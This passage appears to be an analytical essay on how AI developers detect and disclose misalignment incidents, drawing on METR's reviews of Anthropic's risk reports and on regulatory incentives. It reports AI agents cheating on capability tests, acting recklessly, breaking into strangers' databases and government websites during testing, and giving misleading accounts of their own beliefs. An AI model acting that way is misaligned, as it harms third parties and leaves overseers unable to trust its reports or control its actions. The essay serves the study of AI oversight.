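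The collection cannot show how common such behaviour is. METR took 18 cases from its own tests of models' abilities, choosing the most interesting of more than 100 successful attempts at cheating. Companies supplied two more anonymously. Of the 24 cases METR found in public documents, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the long reports that accompany its models, and three came from OpenAI. As with the hospital units, Anthropic may simply have written more down. METR warns that companies may have missed or not reported much worse incidents.

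After the Hugging Face breach, METR asked AI companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, researchers would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, search training data for similar behaviour and interview staff. The interviews matter most for learning why staff missed a warning, because the other sources don't record what they thought.

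### Admitting a flaw and noticing that it has grown

In its Risk Report of 14 August, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from very low in February. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

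These two judgements are compatible. A homeowner with no smoke alarm can be right that the house is probably not on fire. The problem comes when the risk changes and the homeowner doesn't update that estimate.

Before its own incidents, Anthropic had already reported in system cards that its models could be reckless and could interpret evidence in whatever way suited the task. It later judged that the incidents were more severe examples of the same flaw, yet its testing before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The statement "our models are sometimes reckless" was true both before and after the flaw became more dangerous, so it could not be used to detect the change.

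A company's ability to notice that serious incidents are becoming more frequent depends heavily on the share it catches. Suppose these incidents occur at random, averaging four a year, and the company's monitoring catches a quarter of them. It sees one in an average year. If the true rate doubles to eight, it will see two on average, but there is a 41% chance that it will see one or none and conclude that nothing has changed. A company that caught every incident would have only a 10% chance of seeing four or fewer after the same increase. Both companies could openly state that serious incidents sometimes happen, even though the first is much more likely to miss the increase.

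METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) had similar findings about a different danger, AI speeding up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold by 15 July.

Outside reviewers can see only what a company lets them see. The October review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR had far more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion to the November review, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and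 say where redactions had affected the evidence, but readers can't check much of the basis for those conclusions.

*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that since October, six METR staff have had nearly the same access to Anthropic's tools as the company's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic cannot veto the risk analysis they publish. A month earlier, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) had argued that such an arrangement could not work because METR has too few people, its staff have social ties to AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. These are serious objections to treating METR as a regulator, but they matter less for finding missed events, where an outside reviewer helps even without power. Anthropic found its January incident because it was preparing files for METR to read.

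### What disclosure brought

OpenAI's announcement in July led directly to Anthropic's search. Anthropic published its account a week after it began searching and urged other companies to do the same. It later released a transcript of the worst incident so that others could check its analysis. By then its analysis had changed. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to model misalignment, but after replaying them, it decided it had relied too much on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

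That change of mind weakens Google's reason for staying silent. Google argued that Gemini had acted appropriately because it stopped after identifying the companies as real. One of Anthropic's models had also stopped, but when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the transcript, it usually continued the attack. Google may be right about Gemini, but a company that discloses only what it has classed as misalignment has to make that judgment without outside help.

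The disclosures also brought questions from officials, subpoenas and demands to preserve documents. In *AI #181*, Zvi Mowshowitz described the US Congress's questions as "remarkably good". On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month.

Some evidence suggests that companies keep reporting under this pressure. Anthropic later published the January incident, and in October it disclosed that its agents had tried to break into government websites during testing, as Moon reported in *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (2026). OpenAI published six incident reports on 16 September, 12 days after the story about the wiki. Anthropic also received some credit for its candour. Its August Risk Report revealed that for eleven months the company had not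 run its filters against biological weapons on conversations with contractors, 133 million of them according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Most coverage led with something else, and thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* praised the company for revealing alarming facts it didn't have to disclose.

The wiki is the best evidence on the other side. Reuters reported that OpenAI kept quiet about it while dealing with the fallout from Hugging Face, so the consequences of one disclosure may have delayed the next. Meta and Google confirmed their incidents only after journalists had found them. The planned EU investigations concern the two companies that have published most about their own failures. Other companies may conclude that publishing failures invites investigation, although OpenAI's breach was also the most serious of these events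 and would have deserved an investigation however it came out.

The autumn reports can't show how companies will react to formal investigations, because they came before the Commission's plans were known. A rough calculation suggests that what officials penalize will matter more than how large the penalty is. Say that disclosing an incident does a company 10 units of harm through bad publicity and legal fees, and that hiding it does 30 if it comes out. Disclosure is the less harmful choice when the chance of exposure is above one in three. If officials add a penalty of 10 for every incident a company discloses, the threshold rises to two in three. If they instead add a penalty of 30 for hiding an incident that later comes out, it falls to one in six. Journalists, shared testing firms and people who search the web for stray agents raise the chance of exposure.

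The calculation leaves out companies that never search their records. They have no findings to disclose or hide, so a penalty for concealment doesn't affect them. A waiver like the one in American aviation might encourage them to search, but that waiver doesn't cover accidents, and breaking into a stranger's database is probably closer to an accident than to a slip. A regulator could keep the penalty for the break-in and still require every developer to search its records at set intervals, explain how it chose which records to search, and have an outsider plant a few known cases to test how many the search finds.
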